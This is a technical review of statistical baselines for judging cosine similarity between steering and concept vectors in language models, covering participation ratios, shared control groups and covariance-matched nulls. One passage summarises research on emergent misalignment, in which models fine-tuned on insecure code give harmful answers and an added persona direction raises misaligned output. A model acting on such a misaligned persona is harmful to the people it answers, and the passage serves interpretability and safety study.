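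Real differences also vary unevenly, which adds a second term. Chun and colleagues study the participation ratio of a random sample of P inputs and Q neurons and find that its reciprocal is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where γ is the ratio one would measure with unlimited data. A researcher who records all the coordinates of a layer can count the 1/Q term as part of that layer's own ratio. For two randomly signed sums of the same n differences this leaves

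E[cos²] ≈ 1/n + 1/PR.

With n = 50 and PR = 40, the spread is √(0.020 + 0.025), or 0.21, and the z-score of 0.15 falls to 0.7. Going from 50 pairs to 5,000 would lower the spread only to 0.159. Here the participation ratio must include the mean of the differences, since random signs don't remove it. (*SteerCheck* measures how closely such randomly signed vectors still follow the original one, and derives a spread from which n cancels.)

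The formula also requires the two sets of labels to be independent, which they may not be in a real dataset. If honest replies tend to be polite, the labels might agree on 35 of the 50 pairs. If the differences are equal in length and perpendicular to each other, the cosine would then be (35 − 15)/50, or 0.40, even if the activations contained no information about either concept. The researcher can detect this by computing the correlation between the two sets of labels.

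Building the two directions from separate examples removes the 1/n term, however few examples there are, because the chance directions then come from independent noise. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) does this for emotion directions in a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The study splits ten speakers into two halves and compares each emotion's direction from one half with the directions from the other. Across the halves, anger has a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, while happiness has 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with the nearest other emotion. Sadness is far more distinct, as its cosine with itself is 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

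When the study builds the directions from all ten speakers instead, they look more alike, and it attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions to the shared voices. Part of that third may instead come from noise, because five speakers give noisier directions than ten, and independent noise would lower the cosines between halves even if the speakers did not matter. Comparing the cosine between two emotions with the cosine between two estimates of the same emotion avoids this problem, since both come from halves of the same size. By that standard, 0.60 between anger and surprise is nearly as high as a cosine between two estimates of the same emotion can get.

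### A shared control group

Researchers also reuse data when they subtract one set of neutral examples from several sets of concept examples. If a is the mean activation on honest examples, b the mean on polite ones and c the mean on neutral ones, the concept vectors for honesty and politeness are a − c and b − c. We assume that neither concept affects the activations, and that the groups are independent and have nₐ, n_b and n_c examples.

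The noise in c enters both vectors with the same sign. It contributes tr Σ/n_c to their expected dot product, and everything else averages to zero. The squared lengths average tr Σ (1/nₐ + 1/n_c) and tr Σ (1/n_b + 1/n_c), so

E[cos] ≈ (1/n_c) / √((1/nₐ + 1/n_c)(1/n_b + 1/n_c)) = 1 / √((1 + n_c/nₐ)(1 + n_c/n_b)).

With three groups of equal size, the expected cosine is 1/2.

Biologists know the same effect from gene expression data. In *When normalization induces correlation*, Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026) derive that, for independent variables X, Y and Z, the correlation between X − Z and Y − Z is Var(Z) / √((Var(X) + Var(Z))(Var(Y) + Var(Z))). Replacing Var(X), Var(Y) and Var(Z) with tr Σ/nₐ, tr Σ/n_b and tr Σ/n_c gives the formula for concept vectors.

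In a simulation of 1,000 individuals, subtracting a shared reference raised the correlations between independent variables from about 0 to about 0.5. In real measurements from human lung cells, with one randomly chosen gene as the reference, the average correlation between random genes rose from 0.01 to 0.58 under one standard preprocessing method and from 0.20 to 0.62 under another. With more individuals, the simulated correlations clustered more tightly around the inflated value. The individuals correspond to coordinates of an activation, so a wider layer brings the cosine closer to 1/2 instead of 0.

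For groups of equal size, a first-order calculation gives the chance cosine a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.75/√PR. At PR = 40 the standard deviation is 0.12, so the observed cosine of 0.15 is about three standard deviations below the chance mean. Under the isotropic null, the same cosine is 9.6 standard deviations above the mean of zero.

Unequal group sizes can raise or lower the expected cosine. When both concept groups have the same size n, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + n_c/n). A control group a quarter as large as each concept group gives 0.80, and one four times as large gives 0.20. The researcher would need 5.7 times as many neutral examples as honest ones to lower the expected cosine to 0.15. The sign changes if the shared group is the positive side of one vector and the negative side of the other. For equal groups, a − c and c − b have an expected cosine of −1/2.

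A cosine below 1/2 does not show that honesty and politeness oppose each other, because this null assumes that neither concept has any effect. Suppose instead that each concept moves the mean activation by a real amount, with squared length D, in directions that are perpendicular to each other. With n examples in every group,

E[cos] ≈ (tr Σ/n) / (D + 2 tr Σ/n).

If D is a tenth of the total variance, the expected cosine is 0.33 with 10 examples per group, 0.15 with about 47, and 0.01 with 1,000. Two unrelated concepts that both have real effects would therefore be expected to produce the observed value of 0.15 if they shared a control group of about 47 examples.

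We can fix this by splitting the neutral examples at random and subtracting the mean of one half from the honest mean and the mean of the other half from the polite mean. The two controls then have independent noise, so the expected cosine returns to 0. Each control mean becomes noisier, but this is a small drawback if neutral text is easy to obtain. Fukutani and colleagues instead recommend a partial correlation, which removes the part of X and Y that Z predicts. Removing the direction of c from the two concept vectors would not have the same effect, because c consists mostly of the common offset μ, and the shared noise that raises the cosine would remain.

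More data and a divided control do not help when both concepts differ from the neutral examples in the same systematic way. Xu and Sun (2026) found a clear case in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector is the activations under an instruction to apply the framework minus the activations under a neutral instruction to make a decision and explain it.

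In all three language models tested, the direction that separates the two frameworks accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. For vectors of equal length, that corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between them. The rest of each vector was common to both and aligned with the effect of a generic instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It aligned less with the effect of a filler paragraph of the same length, which suggests that the models were responding to the request and not merely to the extra text.

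The steered models' behaviour supports this reading. Naming a framework in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other's, but adding either vector moved both scores similarly. At the lower steering strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in a fifth to more than half of the cases. A neutral baseline doesn't always make vectors this similar, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, had much less in common.

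The cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors is therefore high mostly because both instructions differ from the neutral one in the same way. Subtracting one framework's activations from the other's removes that shared component and leaves the direction that separates the two frameworks.

### Subtracting the grand mean

A researcher with k concepts may have no neutral examples and instead subtract the average of all k group means from each one. With groups of equal size, this average contains a share 1/k of every group's noise. Under the null, the expected dot product of two resulting vectors is −1/k times tr Σ/n, and their expected squared length is (1 − 1/k) times tr Σ/n. The ratio gives

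E[cos] ≈ −1/(k − 1).

The sign is negative because the k vectors must add up to zero. If they have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(k − 1), whether or not the concepts are real. Comparing each concept with the average of all the others gives the same cosines, because this only multiplies each vector by k/(k − 1).

For three concepts the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) reports an example from posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Kopteva divided the posts into three groups by age, averaged the 384-dimensional text embeddings in each group, and subtracted the overall mean. The three resulting vectors were about 120 degrees apart, while random directions in that many dimensions are typically within about 3 degrees of 90. She shows that the subtraction alone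 produces the 120-degree angle and concludes that the pattern is not independent evidence about how the posts are organized.

With ten concepts, the expected cosine is −0.11. At d = 4,096, this is 7.1 standard deviations below 0 under the isotropic null, so a researcher using that null might conclude that the model represents an ordinary pair of concepts as opposites. An observed cosine of +0.15 would be more remarkable than it looks, because it should be compared with −0.11 rather than 0. The shift is at least two standard deviations of the isotropic null for up to 33 concepts.

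### The estimator

All of these results concern differences of means. A probe trained on the same activations with the same meaningless labels can have a very different chance cosine.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) provide a convenient way to compare methods in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Let X be a table with one centred activation in each of its M rows, and let z be the list of labels, coded as +1 and −1. They write a family of linear decoders as

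w = (1/M) G⁻¹ Xᵀ z,

where the matrix G defines the penalty on large weights. When G is the identity and the groups are equal in size, w points along the difference of means. When G is the covariance Σ, w is the linear-discriminant direction, which divides the difference along each axis by that axis's variance. Taking the square root of Σ as G gives the whitened difference, which divides by the standard deviation instead.

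If the labels are uncorrelated with one another and unrelated to the activations, the covariance of w is proportional to G⁻¹ΣG⁻¹. For the three choices of G this is Σ, Σ⁻¹ and the identity. Applying the 1/PR formula to each of them, for a layer in which the variance of axis i is proportional to 1/i, gives the following chance cosines between vectors fitted to separate data:

| Method | Covariance under the null | Participation ratio | Chance spread | z-score of 0.15 |
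|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Σ | 48 | 0.144 | 1.0 |
| Linear discriminant | Σ⁻¹ | 3,072 | 0.018 | 8.3 |
| Whitened difference | Identity | 4,096 | 0.016 | 9.6 |

Every row uses the same activations and labels. For this spectrum, a cosine of 0.15 is ordinary between two difference-of-means vectors, but between two discriminant directions it would be strong evidence that the labels are not meaningless. A null distribution simulated for one method therefore can't be used for another.

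Discriminant directions can have a large chance cosine when a few axes are nearly constant, because inverting Σ gives the most weight to the axes with the least variance. If ten of the 4,096 axes have a thousandth of the variance of the others, the participation ratio is 4,086 for Σ but only 20 for Σ⁻¹. The chance spread for discriminant directions is then 0.22, so a cosine of 0.15 has a z-score of 0.7.

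These figures assume that the researcher knows Σ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so researchers usually add a constant r to each eigenvalue before inverting, as in ridge regression. Under the null, the resulting direction has variance λ/(λ + r)² along an axis with eigenvalue λ. This variance is largest where λ = r, so the choice of r determines which axes dominate the chance directions. A very large r makes the method nearly equivalent to the difference of means.

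Tamang and colleagues prove that the cosine between a mean difference and the corresponding discriminant direction from the same data can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance within groups divided by the smallest. For κ = 100, this worst case is 0.20. In practice, the two directions may nearly coincide. Xu and Sun found that a logistic classifier gave almost the same direction as the mean of the paired differences, a result that strong regularization would tend to produce.

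Such agreement is weak evidence that either method has found a concept. Fit a difference of means and a discriminant direction to the same meaningless labels, and the same noise enters both. Their expected cosine is approximately

E[cos] ≈ d / √(tr Σ · tr Σ⁻¹),

which is 0.47 for the layer in the table. If the two methods use separate data, the mean is 0 and the spread is 1/√(tr Σ · tr Σ⁻¹) times √d, or 0.007, which is less than half of the isotropic 0.016. A cosine of 0.15 between the two methods would thus be surprisingly low on shared examples and about 20 standard deviations above 0 on separate ones.

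## How the 1/√d baseline is used, and how uneven real activations are

Papers published in 2026 still use 1/√d as the baseline for cosines. Many of their results exceed it by a wide margin, including some that the researchers consider uninteresting, so the stronger evidence in these papers comes from other tests. In real models, the spread of chance cosines has been measured at 1.3 to 3.2 times 1/√d, and the average cosine between raw activations is well above zero. Taking differences between activations removes most of that average, but the extra spread can carry over to concept vectors.

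### The yardstick in three papers

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compares steering vectors built from text with those built from images, in three models that generate both with the same weights. It covers eight concepts with two poles each, such as happy/sad and small/large. The text vector is the average activation difference over 100 pairs of short sentences that differ only in the last word. The image vector comes from 100 pictures, each edited once toward each pole. The study divides the cosine between the two vectors by 1/√d, which is 0.016 in the model UniAR, and treats a result above 2 as above the baseline.

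At UniAR's middle layers, the cosine between the text and image vectors is 0.60 for colour (z-score 39), 0.47 for emotion (z-score 30) and 0.14 for peaceful versus chaotic (z-score 9). Size, depth and left-right position have cosines within 0.03 of zero. The text and image vectors are less alike in the other two models, though colour again has the highest cosine at the middle layers, with 0.36 in Liquid and 0.19 in Emu3.5.

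In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) try to make models acknowledge what may have influenced their answers. They give a model multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The main kind of steering vector is the mean activation on responses that mention the cue minus the mean on responses that don't.

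The researchers build such a vector for each of four cues. They calculate that the cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, and conclude that a cosine beyond ±0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. In their smallest space, which has 2,560 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero. In the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four cues have pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82.

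The same null applies to directions in a model's parameter space. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf tests whether the first training step already pushes the model that way. For each of 195 test prompts, Nadaf computes the gradient of the model's preference for a harmful answer over a harmless one, which is the direction of parameter change that raises this preference fastest. The cosine between that gradient and the first training step measures how far the step raises the preference.

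These vectors have one coordinate for each of the P trained parameters, so the null standard deviation is 1/√P. Nadaf checked this formula on the model using a vector of random +1s and −1s, a natural control because the first training step moves almost every parameter up or down by the same amount. The control's cosines with the 195 gradients had a standard deviation of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, which implies a P of about 14 billion, consistent with the model's size. The first step on insecure code had an average cosine of 0.019, more than 2,000 standard deviations above zero.

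### Almost everything passes

Harmless data can produce cosines more than 2,000 standard deviations from zero. In Nadaf's experiment, the first step on benign chat had an average cosine of 0.024. A control that kept the tokens of the insecure code but broke the match between prompts and answers reached 0.032. Every direction computed from real text passes the test against the random baseline, so passing does not show whether the text is harmful.

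Nadaf therefore compares each cosine with a matched control. The main comparison is between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, measured on the same test prompts. The cosine is higher for insecure code by 0.0014 on average, about 7 percent of its value, and the difference is positive in 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts. A test that randomly flips the signs of these differences gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The average difference, which is much smaller than the cosine itself, is the evidence that the intent behind the code matters.

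The isotropic null for subspaces has the same weakness. For each of four topics, Nadaf extracts four directions that capture how activations change when the prompt describes the speaker as reckless instead of cautious. Random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The measured overlap between topics is 0.513, or 657 times the null. But subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlap by 0.801, or about 1,025 times the null, so the factor of 657 doesn't show that personas are special. Nadaf also addresses the more relevant question of whether the persona directions are just style directions, and finds that about 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

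Nguyen and colleagues calculate the 1/√d baseline but in effect use a much stricter standard for alignment. They say that one dataset's vector in Gemma-3 12B aligns with none of the others, although two of its cosines are 0.15 and 0.17, both more than seven standard deviations from zero under the baseline. Their judgement seems right to me in practical terms, but they didn't use the baseline to reach it. In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for two of the cues have a cosine of −0.84, or about −42 standard deviations. Steering has almost no effect on how often that model acknowledges cues, and the researchers decline to interpret the cosine.

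### The case for 1/√d

The 1/√d baseline is easy to compute and needs no data, model access or random seed. Researchers with the same d always get the same baseline, so they can't choose a null that makes their result look better. The baseline also helps rule out numerical coincidence. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, 1/√d is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.47 is about 30 times the baseline and very unlikely to arise by chance.

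The 1/√d baseline also works well as a first filter. It is the smallest chance spread for independent draws from one distribution, so a cosine that fails this test would also fail a stricter test of that kind. Nguyen and colleagues also train steering vectors directly, adjusting them until the model is likely to produce a chosen text. These vectors have cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with the difference-of-means vectors for the same cue, which is small enough to show, without a further baseline, that the directions have little in common.

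Very large cosines often remain well above chance under a stricter null. Even if the participation ratio were only 40, which gives a standard deviation of 0.158 by chance, cosines of 0.7 to 0.9 would be 4.4 to 5.7 standard deviations from zero. Nadaf measured how far three models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shift their activations in the same direction, and found an index of 0.90. Random weight changes matched to the real ones give 0.11, which is eight times the bare chance level of 0.014 but still far below 0.90.

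A large cosine is weaker evidence that two concepts are related when the examples behind both vectors differ from their controls in the same systematic way, as they did for the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. The same may be true of another set of vectors, which Nguyen and colleagues build from templated responses that either acknowledge or ignore the cue. The vectors for different cues have an average cosine of 0.88 at a common layer in Gemma-3 12B, and some of that similarity may come from wording the templates share.

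### Split halves, transfer and interventions

All three papers include evidence that doesn't depend on 1/√d. The cross-modal study randomly splits each set of pairs in half and builds a vector from each half. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, except for the emotion and left-right image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where it ranges from 0.45 to 0.84. If the labels were meaningless, the vectors would agree only by chance, so the high values show that the two poles differ consistently. That difference could include side effects of the image editing.

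Comparing vectors computed from two halves of the data also shows how much noise could be lowering the other cosines. If the two half-sample vectors have a cosine of r and independent noise, the full-sample vector has a cosine of √(2r/(1+r)) with its noise-free version. For r = 0.91 this is 0.98, so noise lowers the cosine between two such vectors by only about 5 percent. If one vector has r = 0.91 and the other has r = 0.45, noise lowers their cosine by about a quarter.

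The study relies mainly on behavioural tests. In one, it adds text vectors to image tokens and image vectors to text tokens, and an automated judge decides whether the output moved toward the intended pole. At UniAR's middle layers, the transferred vectors have on average 84 percent of the native vectors' effect on images and 74 percent on text. Another test applies a camera-height vector, built from images, while the model completes a sentence about where the camera was. The vector shifts the choice of word by 4.50 nats (a logarithmic measure of relative probability), while eight random directions of the same size shift it by −0.17 on average, with a spread of 0.59.

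Transfer and cosine are only loosely related. Their rank correlation is 0.38 across all models, concepts and layer ranges, and it ranges from −0.27 to 0.76 for single models and directions of transfer. In Liquid's middle layers, the text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine of 0.02, about one standard deviation from zero, and correcting for noise would raise it only to about 0.03. Yet the text vector steers images slightly better than the image vector does, partly because image vectors steer images weakly in Liquid.

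Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own transfer tests. On one set of exam questions, vectors built with each of their four methods raise the rate at which Gemma-3 12B acknowledges the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. This includes the trained vectors, even though these were nearly perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors in the setting where the researchers compared directions. A vector's effect depends mostly on the target dataset. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlates at 0.97 with that of the target dataset's own vector, and at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on the dataset it came from.

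The correlation of 0.97 is partly due to measuring both effects on the same test questions. When the researchers measure each effect on a separate half of the questions, the correlation is 0.75, partly because smaller samples are noisier. This check concerns the evaluation, so it does not show whether the vectors themselves are stable.

Nadaf finds that removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduces the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank leaves it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona direction to the original model, which had no such fine-tuning, produces misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Removing the persona subspace also eliminates the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may do more than block the spread of misalignment. Even so, these experiments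 are much stronger evidence about the subspace's role than the factor of 657.

### Averages above zero

The isotropic null predicts that cosines average zero, but researchers have known for years that cosines between word representations in language models don't. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reviews the history. Ethayarajh (2019) found that contextual word representations occupy a narrow cone in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, with average cosines approaching 1 in the upper layers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine in transformers. These are different problems, since a narrow cone implies a large common offset, while a few dominant coordinates can also result from unequal variances.

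Ono and colleagues measure an average cosine of 0.997 between final-layer representations in GPT-2. By the formula for a common offset, this means the squared length of the mean vector is about 330 times the total variance. The average cosine is 0.19 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

Newer models can have large offsets too. In UniAR's middle layers, the cross-modal study finds an average cosine of 0.75 between the activations of random text tokens, 0.74 between those of image tokens, and 0.65 between those of text and image tokens. Relative to the 1/√d baseline, 0.75 has a z-score of 48, higher than that of any pair of steering vectors in the same layers. Some of the similarity between text tokens may arise because the sentences follow fixed templates. The text-text and image-image averages are lower in the other two models, at 0.36 to 0.45 in Emu3.5 and about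 0.50 in Liquid.

Subtracting a common centre removes most of this similarity. After the study scales UniAR's activations to length 1 and subtracts the midpoint between the text and image means, the average cosine is about 0.17 within each kind of token and −0.17 between text and image tokens. These values are consistent with the two means lying on opposite sides of the midpoint. Subtracting the text mean from text activations and the image mean from image activations would remove them too.

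Centring doesn't always make cosines more informative. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compares the distances between demographic groups inside Mistral-7B with the distances between the same groups' survey answers. The mean activation is about 95 percent as long as a typical activation, which implies an average cosine near 0.90 between activations. Subtracting the mean raises the overall correlation with the survey distances from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowers the correlation within each of the three types of group that Robbani measured, such as combinations of age and party. Robbani attributes the overall gain to differences in scale between the types and doesn't use centring in the main results.

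Offsets appear even before the first layer. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) takes 13 models and computes the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings, the fixed vectors a model assigns to its tokens. The averages range from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In every model except RoBERTa-base, at least three quarters of the pairs have a positive cosine. All 13 are small models from the BERT, GPT-2 and T5 generation, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

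### A wider spread

The standard deviation of chance cosines also exceeds 1/√d. In Luisto's 13 models, it is between 1.3 and 3.2 times this isotropic value. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, using layer contributions, the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. The table compares this result with five of Luisto's.

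| Vectors compared | d | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small input embeddings | 512 | 0.06 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| RoBERTa-base input embeddings | 768 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| GPT-2 input embeddings | 768 | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| DistilBERT input embeddings | 768 | 0.53 | 0.102 | 0.036 |
| BERT-large (uncased) input embeddings | 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
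| Llama 3.1 8B contributions of adjacent layers, different tokens | 4,096 | −0.004 | 0.033 | 0.016 |

The rows with a mean near zero are the easiest to interpret. When the offset is large, the standard deviation also reflects how strongly each token shares that offset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unequal variances.

Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers on the same token. It averages about −0.2 in many models, which suggests that the later layer partly reverses the earlier one. They count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. Under the isotropic null, −0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero.

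A stricter baseline pairs one layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's contribution on a different token. This keeps each layer's usual range of outputs and breaks only the link between the two contributions. The standard deviation doubles to 0.033, the value that uniformly random directions would have in about 940 dimensions. The cutoff of −0.1 is now only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, but a typical correction of −0.2 is still 6.0 away.

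The frequency of corrections is stronger evidence than any single correction. If the mismatched cosines are roughly normally distributed, about one in 600 would fall below −0.1. On a typical token in Llama 3.1 8B, between 8 and 11 of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers fall below that threshold. Neither null accounts for each layer taking the previous layer's output as input, so the researchers also scale up one layer's contribution directly. The next layer's opposition to it then grows roughly linearly. In OLMo 7B, the pattern appears only about a fifth of the way through training.

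Patrawala and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the contributions varying much more along some axes than others. In the layers where corrections are most common, the 500 to 800 axes with the most variance, out of 4,096, account for 80 percent of the total variance. The participation ratio could be much lower than this count if a few of those axes held most of the variance.

### From activations to concept vectors

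Most of these measurements describe raw activations or embeddings, but a concept vector is usually a difference, which cancels any shared offset. The averages of 0.997 in GPT-2 and 0.75 in UniAR therefore matter when comparing single activations or uncentred group means, but they don't imply that two difference-of-means vectors will have a high cosine.

In UniAR, the cosine between means and the cosine between difference vectors are so different that neither could be predicted from the other. The average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Even after centring, the means of the happy images and happy sentences have a cosine of −0.34. But the vector from sad to happy images and the vector from sad to happy sentences have a cosine of 0.47.

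Unequal variances don't cancel, so measurements of spread are more relevant to concept vectors than measurements of the average. The Llama result is still indirect, because it concerns what single layers add, not differences between groups of activations. If the same spread of 0.033 applied to the honesty and politeness vectors, their cosine of 0.15 would have a z-score of 4.6 instead of 9.6. That would still be strong evidence against chance, but with a participation ratio of 40, the same cosine would be unremarkable. We can only find out which is closer to the truth by measuring the relevant activations.

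The bias test that Ono and colleagues study offers more direct evidence about differences. The Word Embedding Association Test asks, for example, whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words as opposed to unpleasant ones. It adds and subtracts cosines between individual words. With equally many flowers and insects, the total is proportional to

(mean flower − mean insect) · (mean pleasant − mean unpleasant),

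where every word vector has length 1. The test is thus a dot product of two difference-of-means vectors, and a shared offset largely cancels in both.

Ono and colleagues apply the test before and after whitening, for ten word lists in seven models. Whitening changes whether the result is significant in more than 30 percent of the 70 cases, and it strengthens some of the measured associations and weakens others. Unequal variance may not explain every change, because whitening also subtracts the mean, which affects the lengths of the word vectors before scaling. But the results show that a comparison still depends on the activations' geometry after the offset is removed by taking differences.

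The cosines expected by chance can also be smaller than a single participation ratio would predict. At Emu3.5's middle layers, five of the eight cosines between text and image vectors lie between −0.02 and 0.01. If the chance spread were 0.158 and the concepts were independent, at least five of eight would fall this close to zero only about once in 800 tries. The chance spread for this comparison must therefore be much smaller, probably because text and image activations vary along different axes. The 1/√d baseline may be a reasonable approximation to it.

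The same argument doesn't work for UniAR, where only three of the eight cosines are close to zero. Under a null with a standard deviation of 0.158, that would happen about 15 percent of the time. The cosine of 0.60 for colour would still be 3.8 standard deviations from zero, but the 0.14 for chaos would be only 0.9 standard deviations away, down from 9.

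## Random directions drawn to match the activation covariance

The covariance-matched null compares an observed cosine with the cosines between random directions drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations. It uses covariance measured from the model instead of the participation ratios assumed in the earlier examples.

### The procedure

To test the cosine between an honesty vector and a politeness vector, the researcher takes these steps:

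1. Record n activations h₁, …, hₙ at the same layer and token position as the concept vectors, and compute their mean h̄ and covariance Σ.
2. Draw two independent vectors x and y from N(0, Σ).
3. Divide each vector by its length and take the dot product, which gives one chance cosine.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the chance cosines that are at least as far from 0 as the observed one. Add 1 to this count and 1 to the number of draws, and divide the first by the second to get a two-sided p-value.

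Step 2 doesn't require building a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The researcher can draw n standard normal numbers g₁, …, gₙ and compute

x = (g₁(h₁ − h̄) + … + gₙ(hₙ − h̄)) / √n,

which has exactly the covariance Σ. Each random direction is thus a mixture of real activations with meaningless weights. A difference of means fitted to meaningless labels is also such a mixture, so this null suits difference-of-means vectors. It doesn't suit probe directions, whose chance covariance is different.

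The simulation gives the whole distribution of chance cosines, and it still works when the participation ratio is too low for the earlier 1/√PR formula.

A variant keeps the real honesty vector and draws only the other direction at random. If u is the honesty vector scaled to length 1, then

E[cos²] ≈ uᵀΣu / tr Σ,

which is the share of the total variance that lies along u. Consider again the layer in which the variance of axis i is proportional to 1/i, with a participation ratio of 48. If u points along the first axis, the chance cosine has a spread of about 0.3, and 0.15 has a z-score of 0.5. If u points along the thousandth axis, the spread is 0.011 and the z-score is 14. This variant is appropriate for a researcher who takes the honesty vector as given and doubts only the politeness vector.

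### Earlier uses

Neuroscientists developed this kind of null for recordings of many neurons, where each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another as the animals prepared to reach for a target and then reached for it. They found the ten directions in which activity varied most during preparation, and the ten in which it varied most during movement. They then divided the preparatory variance that the movement directions captured by the most that any ten directions could capture, and got a ratio close to 0.

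Two sets of ten directions could be nearly perpendicular by chance in a space this large. To check, Elsayed and colleagues drew 10,000 random subspaces using the covariance of the activity over the whole task. In both monkeys, the preparation and movement directions overlapped less than the random subspaces did (p < 0.001). Under an isotropic null, an overlap close to 0 would have looked ordinary, because ten uniformly random directions in 127 dimensions capture only 8 percent of the variance on average.

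*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* draws 10,000 single directions this way and computes the angles between all pairs. It warns that uniformly random directions would give p-values that are too small.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used covariance-matched random directions to re-examine an apparent flaw in sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation by combining a few learned directions. Replacing an activation with this approximation changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction, and an earlier researcher had called the errors pathological. Moving the activation in a covariance-matched direction generally had an effect much closer to that of the approximation, although the comparison varied by layer.

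They were concerned that real activations cluster more than Gaussian draws do. But differences between two real activations affected the output about as much as differences between two Gaussian draws. This supports using the Gaussian only indirectly, since the experiment measured changes in predictions, not cosines. A researcher who doubts the Gaussian can use differences between randomly chosen real activations in step 2, much as Patrawala and colleagues paired layer contributions from mismatched tokens.

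### Participation ratios in four chat models

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives the most detailed test of this null on language models. It measures the participation ratio at content tokens, which carry the text of the request, and at the decision token, a control token at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply. The table gives the ratios and the chance spreads they imply. Where content tokens have two values, one is for the last token and the other for the mean over tokens.

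| Model | PR at the decision token | 1/√PR | PR at content tokens | 1/√PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 0.26 | 40 and 63 | 0.16 and 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.34 | 33 and 42 | 0.17 and 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.31 | 27 and 97 | 0.19 and 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 0.33 | not measured | – |

The ratio of 40 in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for content tokens, where a cosine of 0.15 would be 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations from zero. At the decision token, the same cosine would be at most 0.6 standard deviations from zero in any of the four models.

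These ratios come from only 240 texts per model (128 for GPT-OSS), and a small sample lowers the participation ratio. To separate this effect from real narrowness, Reblitz-Richardson shuffles the values of each coordinate among the texts, independently of the other coordinates. This preserves each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. The ratios at the decision token are 4 to 8 percent of those in the shuffled data, so the sample size can't explain why they are so low.

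The simulated null roughly agrees with the formula where the participation ratio is moderate. For a set of OLMo-3 content activations with a ratio of 43, the 95th percentile of the absolute chance cosine is 0.26. A normal distribution with a spread of 1/√43 would put it at 0.30. The formula is a little too high, as expected, because 1/PR is an upper limit on the average squared cosine. (The figure of 0.26 also appears in the table as the spread at OLMo-3's decision token, but this is a coincidence. One is a 95th percentile and the other a standard deviation, and they describe different tokens.)

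### Cosines near and below the null

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computes a refusal direction in OLMo-3 as the difference of means between requests the model refuses and requests it accepts. The same contrast in the base model, before chat training, gives a second direction. The cosine between the two is 0.155, almost the same as the example of 0.15.

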